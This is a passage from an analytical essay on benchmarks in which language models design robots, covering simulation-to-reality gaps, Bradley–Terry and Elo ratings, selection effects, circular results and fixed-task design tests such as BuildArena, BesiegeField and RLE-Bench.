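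To test a simulator's ranking, researchers need to run the same robots or controllers in simulation and in reality and compare the two orders. A common measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five robots, swapping two that are next to each other in the order gives 0.9.

Robotics researchers have started to make such comparisons for controllers. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* by itcanthink mentions PolaRiS, a simulated benchmark whose results correlate well with performance on real robots. The blogger also recalls running a contest at Meta in which robots had to fetch household objects. About 60 teams entered the simulated round, and the organisers tried three of the entries in a real apartment. The same method won both rounds. With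 three finalists, that would happen by luck one time in three, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The organisers had also spent much of their time fixing simulator bugs and adjusting the simulation so that results would carry over.

Even a strong correlation in such tests would not transfer directly to ArtifactArena. Researchers comparing controllers usually keep the robot fixed. Because that robot exists and its motors have known limits, they can adjust the simulator until it matches the real robot's behavior. In ArtifactArena, every robot has a different body. One may perform as well when built as it did in simulation, another may burn out its motors, and a third may be impossible to assemble. The simulator's errors can therefore change the rankings in a way that they could not if every robot had the same body.

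Selecting robots by tournament makes the simulator's errors matter more, because the robots that do best in simulation are more likely than the rest to have benefited from those errors. A wedge that wins partly because its simulated blade cannot bend will rank high alongside wedges that are simply better. When someone builds the robots, the performance of the top ones should therefore drop more on average than that of the middling ones, even if most of their advantage is real.

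A physical test could use robots built at one-tenth scale. The ring would be 1.5 metres across, close to the size of a standard robot-sumo ring, and the heaviest robots would weigh 800 grams instead of 800 kilograms. A wedge's relative grip does not depend on its size. The models would need a new prompt that described real motors, batteries and sensors, because robots designed for the present arena would mostly fail from problems their designers had no reason to consider. Researchers could then simulate the new robots, build them, and compare the simulated and physical rankings. They would need several robots from each model, since one badly soldered wire could otherwise lower a good designer's ranking.

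Tiwary and colleagues say their benchmark's main limitation is the gap between simulation and reality, because a robot that works in MuJoCo may not work in the real world. They expect the gap to narrow until people can print the robots, assemble them and have them fight, using the same arena and harnesses. Every robot on the leaderboard now exists only in simulation, so the paper's subtitle, *Evaluating Models by What They Build in the Physical World*, describes that future more accurately than the present results.

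## How match results become a ranking

Even a perfect simulator would produce only a list of wins, losses and draws. To turn that list into a ranking of models, the organisers need a rating formula and a rule for choosing which robots represent each model. ArtifactArena uses a standard formula. The choice of robots needs more scrutiny because it changes what a rating means, and replaying matches would not reveal its effect.

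### The Bradley–Terry formula

Tiwary and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each robot a positive number for its strength, *s*, and takes robot A's chance of beating robot B to be A's share of their combined strength:

*P*(A beats B) = *s*ᴀ / (*s*ᴀ + *s*ʙ)

The odds that one robot beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a robot of strength 3 should win three matches out of four against a robot of strength 1. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, the odds multiply, so A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C, even if A and C have never met.

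The Elo scale uses logarithms to turn this multiplication into addition. A robot's rating is 1000 + 400 log₁₀ *s*, and putting that into the formula gives

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is A's rating minus B's. For GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1, *D* is 229. Dividing by 400 gives 0.5725, and 10 to the power of −0.5725 is about 0.268. The predicted chance is 1/1.268, which is the 79 per cent given earlier.

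A computer fits the ratings by finding the numbers that bring each robot's predicted total score as close as possible to its actual total. When every robot has played every other the same number of times, the ratings put the robots in the same order as total points would, and add only the size of the gaps between them.

If ratings were based on match results alone, a robot with a perfect record would get an infinite rating. Tiwary and colleagues prevent this with a prior, an assumption made before any results come in, that ratings follow a normal distribution around 1000 with a standard deviation of 800. The prior is weak enough that if one robot won all 22 matches against another, their ratings could still differ by about 900 points. It also fixes the average rating at exactly 1000.

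Draws count as half a win for each side, which reduces the stronger robot's lead. Suppose one robot has 10 wins, 10 draws and 2 losses against another. It scores 15 out of 22, which corresponds to a lead of about 130 points. If the organisers ignored draws, it would score 10 out of 12, a lead of about 280 points. Counting draws as half-wins is the more cautious choice, and it gives a robot that avoids its opponent for five minutes some credit for surviving.

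### Two rounds of matches

Each model had three runs with each of the three harnesses, so it could send up to nine robots to the tournament. In the first round, these finalists played the finalists of other models. Each pair played twice from each of three random starts, swapping places as usual, for a total of six matches.

The best finalist from each combination of model and harness advanced to the second round, called the Champion Round. There were 59 champions out of a possible 63, because some combinations produced no usable robot. They played a new round robin with 11 starts, or 22 matches, per pair, for a total of more than 36,000 matches. A model's headline rating is the highest that any of its champions reached in this round.

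A champion plays more than 1,200 matches, so luck in individual matches has little effect on its rating. The rating's standard error is roughly 10 points if the champion's opponents are about as strong as it is, and somewhat more if they are not. The result between two particular robots is much less certain, since two equally good robots could easily finish 14–8 after 22 matches.

The published error bars account for variation among finalists as well as in match results. Tiwary and colleagues recalculated the ratings 1,000 times. Each time, they drew at random, with repeats allowed, from the three finalists for each model and harness and from the match results, then chose the champions again before refitting. They did not redo the earlier choice of a finalist within each run, so they call the bars a lower bound on the uncertainty.

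The error bars also account for the chance that a model was lucky in its runs, but barely account for the chance that it was unlucky. Drawing three robots at random, with replacement, from the three a model built misses the best one in 8 cases out of 27, but it can never produce a better robot than the model built. The paper is also inconsistent about how many matches per pair of finalists the error bars are based on. It gives six when it describes the first round and 22 when it describes the error bars.

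### Replaying the same robots

The researchers also tested directly whether the ranking depended on the random starts. They played two complete round robins with the 21 robots behind the headline ratings, unchanged. Each round robin used 11 starts, and no start appeared in both. Each had 4,620 matches, 22 for each of the 210 pairs of robots. Both ran on the same version of the software, so a change in the code could not explain any difference.

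The two rankings were almost the same. Their rank correlation was 0.984, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.948 to 0.990, so a typical model moved by about one place. Of the 210 pairs of models, 201 stayed in the same order, seven swapped and two became ties. The top three did not change.

This is strong evidence of reliability, but only for these particular robots. The models designed no new robots for the replay, so it doesn't measure how good a model's next robot would be, which is what matters to someone choosing a model to design robots. If GPT-6 Astra's winning robot came from an unusually good run, it would have won just as often in both round robins, and the rank correlation would have been just as high.

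To find out whether the headline ranking would hold up, the organisers would have to repeat the design stage and compare the new ranking with the old one, as they did for the random starts. Running all 21 models through the three harnesses again, three times each, would take up to 1,890 calls. A simpler first step would be to publish the spread of ratings among each model's finalists. A model's headline rating would probably hold up in a repeat if its nine robots all fell within 50 points of each other, but it might not if they ranged over 400 points.

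### The best of up to 90 robots

The spread also matters because the headline rating results from repeated selection. In the two simpler harnesses, the model is asked for ten robots in each run, and the best one enters the tournament. The tournament results then determine the best of three runs, and the leaderboard shows the best of three harnesses. A model that uses all its calls could design up to 90 robots, but only one determines its position.

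Picking the best of several attempts favours models whose results vary. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of nine is 1.49 above it. Consider two invented models:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of its finalists | 1200 | 1100 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 150 |
| Expected best of three | 1242 | 1227 |
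| Expected best of nine | 1274 | 1323 |

A typical finalist from the steady model would beat a typical finalist from the erratic model about 64 per cent of the time. The steady model is also slightly ahead if each model enters its best of three. With nine finalists each, the erratic model leads by 49 points, although neither model has become better at designing robots.

Real finalists will not fit this example exactly. They come from three different harnesses, and each run's finalist is chosen through matches between the model's own robots, so it may not be the robot that would do best against other models' robots. Some models also have fewer than nine finalists because their runs failed. They benefit less from selection, so extreme unreliability still puts a model at some disadvantage.

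The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the headline ratings might change if the models designed new robots. If the ratings of each model's finalists had a standard deviation of 100 points, the rating of its best of nine would vary by about 60 points from one complete experiment to the next, several times the variation from match luck. GPT-6 Astra's 229-point lead would probably remain, but Claude Fable 5.1's 87-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash would have perhaps one chance in seven of disappearing. The 100-point figure is a guess, and the real spread could be much smaller or larger.

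Selection of this kind caused a dispute over Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on people's votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of its comparisons and found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team then tried the method themselves. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

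The paper's simulations suggest that testing more versions brings a larger gain, but its estimates of the gain differ. It reports about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family could be tested privately.

ArtifactArena's comparison avoids the unfair part of this, because all 21 models had the same number of runs and the rule is public. It also removes one source of inflation that affected Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and one copy scored higher only by luck. In ArtifactArena, finalists play new matches in the Champion Round, so one that qualified through lucky results is unlikely to keep that advantage. Only the final choice between harnesses uses the same results that the leaderboard reports,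 and with an error of about 10 points, that choice can inflate scores only slightly.

The remaining advantage comes from having designed one unusually good robot. Tiwary and colleagues intentionally judge each model by the best artifact it produces. Engineers also build several prototypes and keep the best, so a headline rating is a fair measure of how good a robot a model can make in 90 tries. A reader who expects to ask a model for only one robot needs the average of the finalists instead, along with the share of runs that failed.

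### When strength goes round in a circle

Bradley–Terry ratings assume that strength is transitive, so a robot that beats a strong opponent should also beat weaker ones. Results between robot designs may instead form a cycle. A low wedge might get under a tall rammer, the rammer might knock over a robot with a long lifting arm, and the arm might reach over the wedge and flip it.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time. Every robot wins half its matches, so all three get a rating of 1000. The formula then predicts an even contest for every pair, which is wrong by 30 percentage points. Suppose someone then enters an exact copy of B. The two Bs split their matches with each other, but A gains a second opponent it usually beats, and C gains one it usually loses to.

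| Robot | Score without the copy | Rating | Score with the copy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1000 | 60% | 1053 |
| B (and its copy) | 50% | 1000 | 50% | 1000 |
| C | 50% | 1000 | 40% | 947 |

A now leads C by 106 points, although no robot has changed. The formula predicts that A would beat C 65 per cent of the time, but A would win only 20 per cent of the time. Adding more copies of B would widen the gap until A was about 240 points above B and C was about 240 points below it.

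We can test whether ratings can describe a set of results exactly by taking any three robots, A, B and C, and multiplying the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The product has to be 1. In the earlier chain, A was a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B a 3-to-1 favourite over C, so C's odds against A were 1 to 6, and the product is 2 × 3 × 1/6 = 1. In the circle, the product is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so ratings can't describe those results exactly.

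Such circles occur in serious competition. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) looked at three programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other a network that suggests moves. The third was a rival program called Zen. The table shows how often the first program in each pair won.

| Pair | Actual | Predicted by Elo | Predicted by extended Elo |
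|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging AlphaGo against move-suggesting AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Move-suggesting AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against position-judging AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Ordinary Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. The researchers' extended version predicted the right one in all three. It gives each player two more numbers that describe how its style matches up with others, so it needs enough matches to estimate them, and it does not produce a single order from best to worst.

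### How circular the robot contest was

Circles do not seem to matter much at the top of ArtifactArena's leaderboard. The highest-rated finalist, which GPT-6 Astra designed through revision, won 91 per cent of its matches in the first round. That figure alone does not rule out a circle, because a robot could reach it by beating nine-tenths of the field every time and always losing to the rest. But when Tiwary and colleagues compared only the robots from revision, GPT-6 Astra's beat every other model's, and the same was true of its robot from separate attempts. A robot that beats all the others cannot be part of a circle. Copies could still keep it out of first place if it beat the copied robot only narrowly while a rival beat that robot almost every time. The revised robot's 91 per cent makes this less likely, because few of its opponents can have come close to an even score against it.

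One sentence in the paper contradicts this account. In a passage about how often each model's designs qualified, the researchers call Gemini 3.1 Pro the model "whose champion won the cross-model tournament". The leaderboard and the 91 per cent figure both put GPT-6 Astra's robot first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is not in the top three. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version of the tournament, and readers can ignore it.

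The ranking is less clear further down. Tiwary and colleagues report that higher-rated robots did not always beat lower-rated ones, and that no model dominated among the robots from the open-ended workshop. Some of these upsets must be luck, since a robot that would win 55 per cent of its matches in the long run has about a one in four chance of losing a 22-match series. Others may be real mismatches between designs, and the paper does not separate the two.

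*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which studies rankings that language models produce by comparing items in pairs, offers a way to measure this. It counts circular triads, which are sets of three in which each item beats one of the others and loses to the other. The count needs no new comparisons and measures how well any single order can fit the results. The 59 champions form 32,509 sets of three. If every series were a coin toss, about a quarter of those sets, or some 8,100, would be circular. A count of a few hundred would mean that one order describes the field well, while several thousand would make the middle of the leaderboard hard to interpret. All the matches are on the project's website, so anyone could do the count.

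A robot's rating may also depend on which other robots are in the field. OpenAI developed seven of the 21 models, and each model could have up to three champions. If one company's models tend to build similar robots, a rival that happens to be good against that type gains rating points by repeatedly beating what is partly the same robot. Refitting the ratings with each company's robots left out in turn would show how large this effect is.

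### Ratings that copies cannot change

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, called Nash averaging. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a robot without knowing the other's choice. A player may choose at random, with a fixed probability for each robot. The method finds probabilities that no opposing choice can beat on average and, if several sets qualify, uses the most even one. It then scores every robot by its average result against opponents drawn with those probabilities.

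In the circle of three, the best mixture is one-third of each robot, and all three get the same score. If a copy of B enters, each B gets a sixth, A and C keep their thirds, and every score stays the same. Adding weak robots doesn't change the scores either, because the best mixture leaves them out.

The method has a serious drawback when one robot beats all the others, as GPT-6 Astra's does among the revised robots. Both managers would always choose that robot, so every other robot's score would depend entirely on its matches against it. A robot that lost to it 20–2 would rank above one that lost 21–1, even if the second did much better against everyone else. In the Champion Round, the method would base each rating on 22 matches and discard more than a thousand. Balduzzi and colleagues call the method "a harsh master" and warn that a small change in the results can change the mixture abruptly.

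*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to contests that don't fit the two-manager game. It treats the comparison of chatbots as a game with three players, one of whom chooses the question. It also reports a simulation in which developers build each new model to get the highest possible rating. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the questions tested most often when they were rated by Elo, but kept a broader range of skills under the copy-proof ratings. Elo could have a similar effect in a robot contest full of scoops, since the quickest way to gain points would be to get better at beating scoops.

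*Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents another copy-proof method for games with any number of players. Organisers don't need either extension for one-on-one robot matches, where the original method works, but they would need a similar one to rate robots that fight in groups.

The most practical course for ArtifactArena would be to keep the Bradley–Terry ratings and publish a copy-proof score beside them. Where the two agree, a robot's position can't be due to which other robots were entered. A reader who wants to compare only two models can also look at the matches between their robots. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that, on leaderboards that combine many tasks, no third model can change a comparison based on counting the tasks where one model does at least as well as another. But such pairwise results can form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then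 they don't give a ranking.

### How few results could change the leader

A leaderboard can also be fragile simply because two models have similar ratings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick way to find the results that most support a given order. The method estimates how much each result contributes to the gap between two competitors, removes the most influential results and recalculates the ratings.

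Removing two of the 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the model that had been second had lost to an opponent ranked below 40th. Other contests varied widely in how many results had to be removed to change the leader.

| Contest | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
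| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena, votes on websites | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did best because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. The test is deliberately strict, since it searches for the results whose removal would change the ranking most. A close ranking will always fail it, and failing means that the top two are nearly level, which a reader could often tell from the ratings.

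No one has published this check for ArtifactArena, but its leader should easily stay first. Each champion's rating is based on more than 1,200 matches, so a single result can move it by only a point or two, and a handful could not overturn a lead of 229 points. In the middle of the table, where a few points may separate two models, one or two results could change their order. The seven pairs that swapped places in the replay were presumably this close.

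Extra robot matches need only computing time, whereas Chatbot Arena has to wait for people to vote. But playing 22 matches for every pair uses that time inefficiently. If one robot wins the first ten matches, the next 12 add little information, while separating two robots 10 rating points apart with confidence would take about 4,600 matches between them. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) note the same problem with the fixed schedule in *Game Arena*, a Kaggle platform on which language models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, and they plan to assign more games to pairs whose order is still in doubt.

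### A scale that moves

Even if strength is perfectly transitive, a robot's rating changes when new robots join, because the average rating is always 1000. If 20 new robots joined a field of 20 and were on average 400 points weaker, the original robots' average would rise from 1000 to 1200, although the gaps between them would stay the same. If the newcomers were stronger, the original robots' ratings would fall. A rating of 1310 in October 2026 and one of 1310 a year later could therefore belong to robots of very different strength.

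Other leaderboards tie their scale to a fixed reference. Chatbot Arena fixes the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the rating of the lowest-rated chess player to zero. They also play the models against Stockfish, a conventional chess program with adjustable strength, so that readers can relate the ratings to an outside standard. ArtifactArena could do the same by keeping a few robots of different strengths as permanent opponents with fixed ratings.

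A benchmark of robot designs can keep old entries in its ranking unusually easily. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that companies often retire language models, which breaks the links between old results and new ones. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. A robot, however, is only a pair of text files, so the organisers can enter it against new opponents for years after the model that designed it has gone, without paying for any more model calls.

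The remaining choice is how many existing robots a new one should face. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for programs that write software, ten agents played a full round robin of 45 matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later and played only five of those agents. Playing fewer matches saves money when each one requires new work from two language models. But if results are partly circular, a late entrant's rating depends on which five opponents it meets. A new robot in ArtifactArena should play the whole field, because doing so takes only some processor time.

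## Simulated design tests without an opponent

A contest rating of 1310 does not show whether a robot could carry a load or stay upright while reaching for a shelf. Several research groups use simulators to test each robot without an opponent, scoring it on a set task such as holding up a weight.

### Two tests built on one game

Besiege is a commercial game in which players build vehicles and siege engines from standard parts and test whether they work in a physics simulation. Two groups each turned it into a benchmark at about the same time.

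Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BuildArena*, set nine language models three kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty:

- **Transport.** The model first builds a four-wheeled vehicle that can drive. At the higher levels the vehicle must carry a load, and the prompt no longer mentions four wheels.
- **Support.** The model builds a bridge that holds a minimum weight. The gap widens with each level.
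- **Lift.** The model builds a rocket engine with more thrust than weight, then a rocket-powered aircraft that must reach a set height. At the third level it builds the engine and frame separately and joins them.

The model adds one part at a time. For example, it might issue a command to attach a wheel to a particular face of a block. A program that reproduces the game's building rules then either returns a description of the result or rejects the command and returns the reason. The same model fills five roles: planning the machine, drafting it, reviewing the draft, suggesting each step and issuing the commands. For vehicles it also chooses which control keys to press and when.

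*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated design test called BesiegeField. The model writes out a whole machine at once, using 27 kinds of part, including wheels, hinges, springs and counterweights. Each entry specifies the new part, the existing part it attaches to and the face where they meet. The model doesn't design the controls, because the powered parts switch on according to a fixed schedule. BesiegeField therefore tests only the machine's body, whereas ArtifactArena tests the body and controller together.

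The main benchmark has seven tasks: driving, throwing a boulder, delivering a stone, jumping, lifting, flying and linking gears. Even without an opponent, the rules need to prevent shortcuts. A machine could otherwise score well at throwing by carrying the boulder forwards or letting it roll, so a wall surrounds the building area.

### How often the machines worked

Xia and colleagues ran each model 64 times on every level of every task. The strongest model, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so these figures come from models about a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

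| Task and level | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport 1 | 78% | 25% | 17% |
| Transport 2 | 23% | 0% | 5% |
| Transport 3 | 27% | 9% | 16% |
| Support 1 | 86% | 47% | 45% |
| Support 2 | 59% | 16% | 9% |
| Support 3 | 11% | 0% | 3% |
| Lift 1 | 95% | 31% | 11% |
| Lift 2 | 11% | 31% | 3% |
| Lift 3 | 17% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-5 did best on every level except the second Lift level. Its success rate at bridge building fell from 86 to 11 per cent as the gap widened, a drop that a single average would hide. Several models did better on the third Transport level than on the second, so the levels the researchers expected to be harder were not always harder for the models.

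The most common errors during construction were placing a part where there already was one and attaching a part to a face already in use. Both suggest that the models lost track of the machine's shape as it grew. Zhang and colleagues found that for many machines in BesiegeField, the model described a sensible plan but made mistakes in assembly, such as facing a wheel the wrong way or attaching an arm to the wrong block.

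A March 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best overall on BesiegeField. The results for four of the tasks also include scores for an experienced player of the game.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best | Experienced player, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, successes out of 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Jumping, successes out of 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivery, distance | 32.6 | 45.8 | 88.8 |
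| Flying, height | 30.5 | 38.5 | 256.2 |

On the gear task, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts. Kimi K2 succeeded in five and Claude Opus 4 in four, while placing the gears at random succeeded in five.

### One model, two very different results

Both benchmarks tested GPT-5. In BuildArena, it produced a working vehicle in 78 per cent of attempts, three times as often as any other model. In BesiegeField's driving task, it came eighth out of nine. Its final machines travelled an average distance of 8.4, compared with 30.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

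Zhang and colleagues also ran a search without a language model. It assembled legal machines at random, changed them at random and used the simulated scores to choose among them. With the same number of simulated tests, its machines averaged 10.4, slightly better than GPT-5's.

The most likely cause of the difference is the harness. In BuildArena, a model gets a description of the machine after every step and can choose controls to suit what it has built. In BesiegeField, it has to plan the whole machine in advance and can't change the controls if the wheels turn the wrong way. The physics cannot explain the difference, because both benchmarks run on the same game, and neither can broken files, because all eight of GPT-5's vehicles in BesiegeField were valid. The samples also differ greatly in size, with 64 attempts in BuildArena and eight machines in BesiegeField. A reader of either benchmark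 alone would get a badly misleading idea of how well GPT-5 designs vehicles.

The random search also shows that BesiegeField's throwing task is hard to solve by luck with a small search budget. Random machines averaged 0.9, against 15.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer coding agent, listed as Codex 5.5, averaged 48 at driving when it could look at images of its machine, well above Gemini, but only 5.9 at throwing. A catapult needs several parts to move in the right order, and general coding skill was apparently not enough to achieve that.

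### What feedback and training changed

In BesiegeField, a model first revises its machine without seeing a test and then revises it again with simulation results. The average distance of Gemini 2.5 Pro's vehicles fell from 27.9 to 17.8 after the first stage and rose to 30.0 after the second. The score of its catapults barely changed in the first stage and almost doubled in the second, from 8.2 to 15.7.

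Little of that gain came from picking the best of many revisions. When the researchers kept a random valid revision at each round instead of the highest-scoring one, Gemini's catapults still averaged 15.0. The comparison involves only a handful of machines, but it suggests the model was making some use of the results. A record of where the boulder went or which part broke helped more than a score alone.

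Xia and colleagues report a larger improvement, but it overstates the effect of feedback. They took 18 failed bridges by Seed 1.6, a model from ByteDance, and let the model try again with the simulation results. Thirteen passed on the next attempt, and all 18 had passed by the fifth round. But Seed 1.6 succeeds at this level 45 per cent of the time without feedback, so fresh attempts alone would have produced passing designs for about eight of the 18 at the first retry and about 16 after four retries. Feedback probably helped the bridges pass sooner, but most would have passed eventually without it.

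The evidence is weaker still on the second Lift level. Three models failed all 192 of their first attempts, then succeeded in six of 768 further attempts with an extra agent analysing each failure. These results would be unsurprising if the models' true success rate had been under 1 per cent throughout.

The five-role procedure also made a large difference. On the easiest bridge, Seed 1.6 succeeded 45 per cent of the time with all five roles, 23 per cent when it worked alone and 5 per cent with two roles. GPT-5 succeeded 66 per cent of the time when it was shown an example bridge that held three times the weight of its own average bridge, compared with 86 per cent without the example. The researchers think that it copied the example instead of working out a design.

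Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on the tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on 9,982 machines designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used reinforcement learning with the simulated score as the reward. The best machine in a fixed number of attempts improved substantially, but the average did not always improve. The model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of a mechanism it already tended to use, and its designs became less varied. The training made it better at producing one kind of catapult, which would suit a developer seeking a high score but is not the same as getting better at design.

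### Scoring each requirement separately

The fixed-task test most similar to ArtifactArena is part of *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a broader set of 51 robotics tasks in controlling robots, training them, interpreting sensors and designing hardware. *RLE-Bench* tested 11 models in September 2026, each working inside a coding tool that let it write files and run programs. GPT-6 Astra came first with 73.4 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 64.0 and Claude Opus 5 with 53.4.

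Two of the tasks involve mechanical design. In one, the model has two hours to design a wheeled base that can carry any of three standard robot arms while the arm reaches 12 points on a shelf. As in ArtifactArena, the model submits a MuJoCo body file and a Python controller. The score for each requirement comes from the arm that does worst on it.

| Requirement | Weight | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
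|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid structure | 15% | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Size, mass and materials | 35% | 61 | 65 | 34 |
| Stability at rest | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability in motion | 20% | 56 | 31 | 91 |
| Reaching the shelf | 15% | 92 | 83 | 0 |
| Final score | | 61 | 56 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.8's base was the steadiest of all 11 in motion, but it failed a basic structural check, which capped its final score at 15. Without the cap it would have scored about 42. An engineer could tell what to repair from these results, which are more detailed than a win or a loss.

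All 11 models scored zero for stability at rest, so this requirement can't show which model is better. Ma and colleagues attribute the zeros to a failure to reason about how a loaded arm affects the base beneath it. That may be right, but the test could also be too strict. A human-designed base that passed the same test would rule out the second explanation.

The other mechanical task is to add springs and counterweights to a small hand-held arm, used to steer a larger robot, so that the arm stays in place when the operator lets go. Claude Opus 5 came first with 56.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 54.4. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average over both design tasks, at 57.9, against 54.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. These gaps are much smaller than those in the overall index, and each score comes from a single run.

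A single run can mislead in this kind of work. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gave 12 models three attempts at each of 101 engineering tasks. OpenAI's o1 passed all three attempts on 62 per cent of the tasks it passed at least once, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 20 per cent, so results often changed from one attempt to the next.

The benchmark EngDesign covers nine fields, from computer chips to bridges and robots. Each task comes with a simulation or other program that tests the design, a worked solution that passes, and a list of requirements. The requirements, 473 across all tasks, are marked separately, so a design that fails as a whole can still earn some of the marks. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, met every requirement in 34 per cent of its attempts. On the seven mechanical tasks, the highest rate was 29 per cent, or six attempts out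 of 21, and no model passed any of the five tasks on analogue circuits.

### Two lifters with the same score

An invented example shows how much a fixed task can leave out. Suppose the task is to raise a 100-kilogram block by half a metre with a machine built from ArtifactArena's parts and materials. Machine A weighs 800 kilograms and has rubber wheels, while Machine B weighs 250 kilograms and has plastic ones. Each has an arm that reaches 1 metre past its front wheels, with a 1,200 newton-metre motor at the arm's base.

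Holding the block level with the pivot takes 981 newton metres of torque, so both motors are strong enough. If each machine's weight is centred 60 centimetres behind its front wheels, neither tips over. B has the smaller margin, because its 250 kilograms at 0.6 metres produce a moment of 150 kilogram-metres, against 100 for the block's 100 kilograms at 1 metre. Both machines pass and score 100 per cent.

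In the ring, A would win nearly every match against B, and its rating could be many hundreds of points higher. A can push with about 12,560 newtons before its wheels slip, while B can resist with only about 610. If A drives into B at the centre of the platform and pushes at its limit, B reaches the edge in a little over a second.

The contest also misses some design faults. If A's designer had fitted an arm motor of 600 newton metres, A could no longer lift the block, but it would still push B off the platform just as easily. The scoring also affects which robot ranks first. A lifting task that rewarded low weight, as RLE-Bench does, would put B first, because B does the same job with less than a third of A's mass. For someone who wants a warehouse lifter, the fixed task is the better guide, because choosing by the contest result would give them the wrong robot.

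### What a fixed score is good for, and how it wears out

A model's score on a fixed task doesn't depend on which other models are tested. A bridge either holds the required weight or it doesn't. If someone ran GPT-6 Astra on BuildArena's widest gap, they could compare the result directly with GPT-5's 11 per cent from 2025 without running GPT-5 again, provided they kept the game version, the prompts and the five roles unchanged. In ArtifactArena, such a comparison requires old robots to fight new ones.

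A task with a pass mark can saturate, unlike a contest. BesiegeField's lifting task is nearly saturated, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 9.8 out of 10. Harder levels, like those in BuildArena's bridge task, postpone the problem, and so does measuring how far or how high a machine goes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best flying machine reached 38.5 and the experienced player's best reached 568, so models still have plenty of room to improve.

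A fixed objective is also easier to tune for. Zhang and colleagues openly trained on the score, and a company could do the same before releasing a model without disclosing it. Ma and colleagues found a milder version in their tasks on training robot controllers, where models could check their progress as they worked. Final scores stayed within 5 points of the practice scores when the final test resembled the practice one, but fell by 19 points in one simulator and 41 in another when the test added disturbances that the models had not seen. Hidden tests are a good defence as long as they stay hidden. A contest offers some protection because new opponents create new problems.

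### Problems that go away with the opponent

Scoring each machine alone removes the problems that circular results, copied robots and weak fields cause for ratings. But a benchmark can reintroduce relative scores when it combines its tasks. Xia and colleagues rank models by combining their places on each task, so a model's overall position depends partly on which others took part. RLE-Bench avoids this by averaging actual scores, but each of its two mechanical design tasks counts for an eighth of the index, as much as 22 of the kitchen tasks combined, in which models control a robot directly. One unlucky run on the wheeled base could therefore move a model several places.

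Removing the opponent doesn't eliminate simulator errors and may make them easier to exploit. A fixed task uses the same physics every time, so a flaw that helps a machine once will help it on every run. In a contest, a rival may disturb the machine before it can benefit. Removing the opponent doesn't reduce harness effects either, as GPT-5's two results show. RLE-Bench has a version of this problem because the OpenAI and Anthropic models each worked in their own company's coding tool.

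ArtifactArena's organisers could use both methods by also measuring each existing robot's pushing force, braking distance and ability to recover from being overturned. Each robot would then have a rating and a set of fixed scores. If GPT-6 Astra's robot pushed no harder and braked no better than Claude Fable 5.1's, its advantage would have to come from how it deals with opponents. The controllers are written to face an opponent, so the organisers would need to supply a passive one, such as the plastic slab from the qualifying trials.

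## Comparison with static benchmarks

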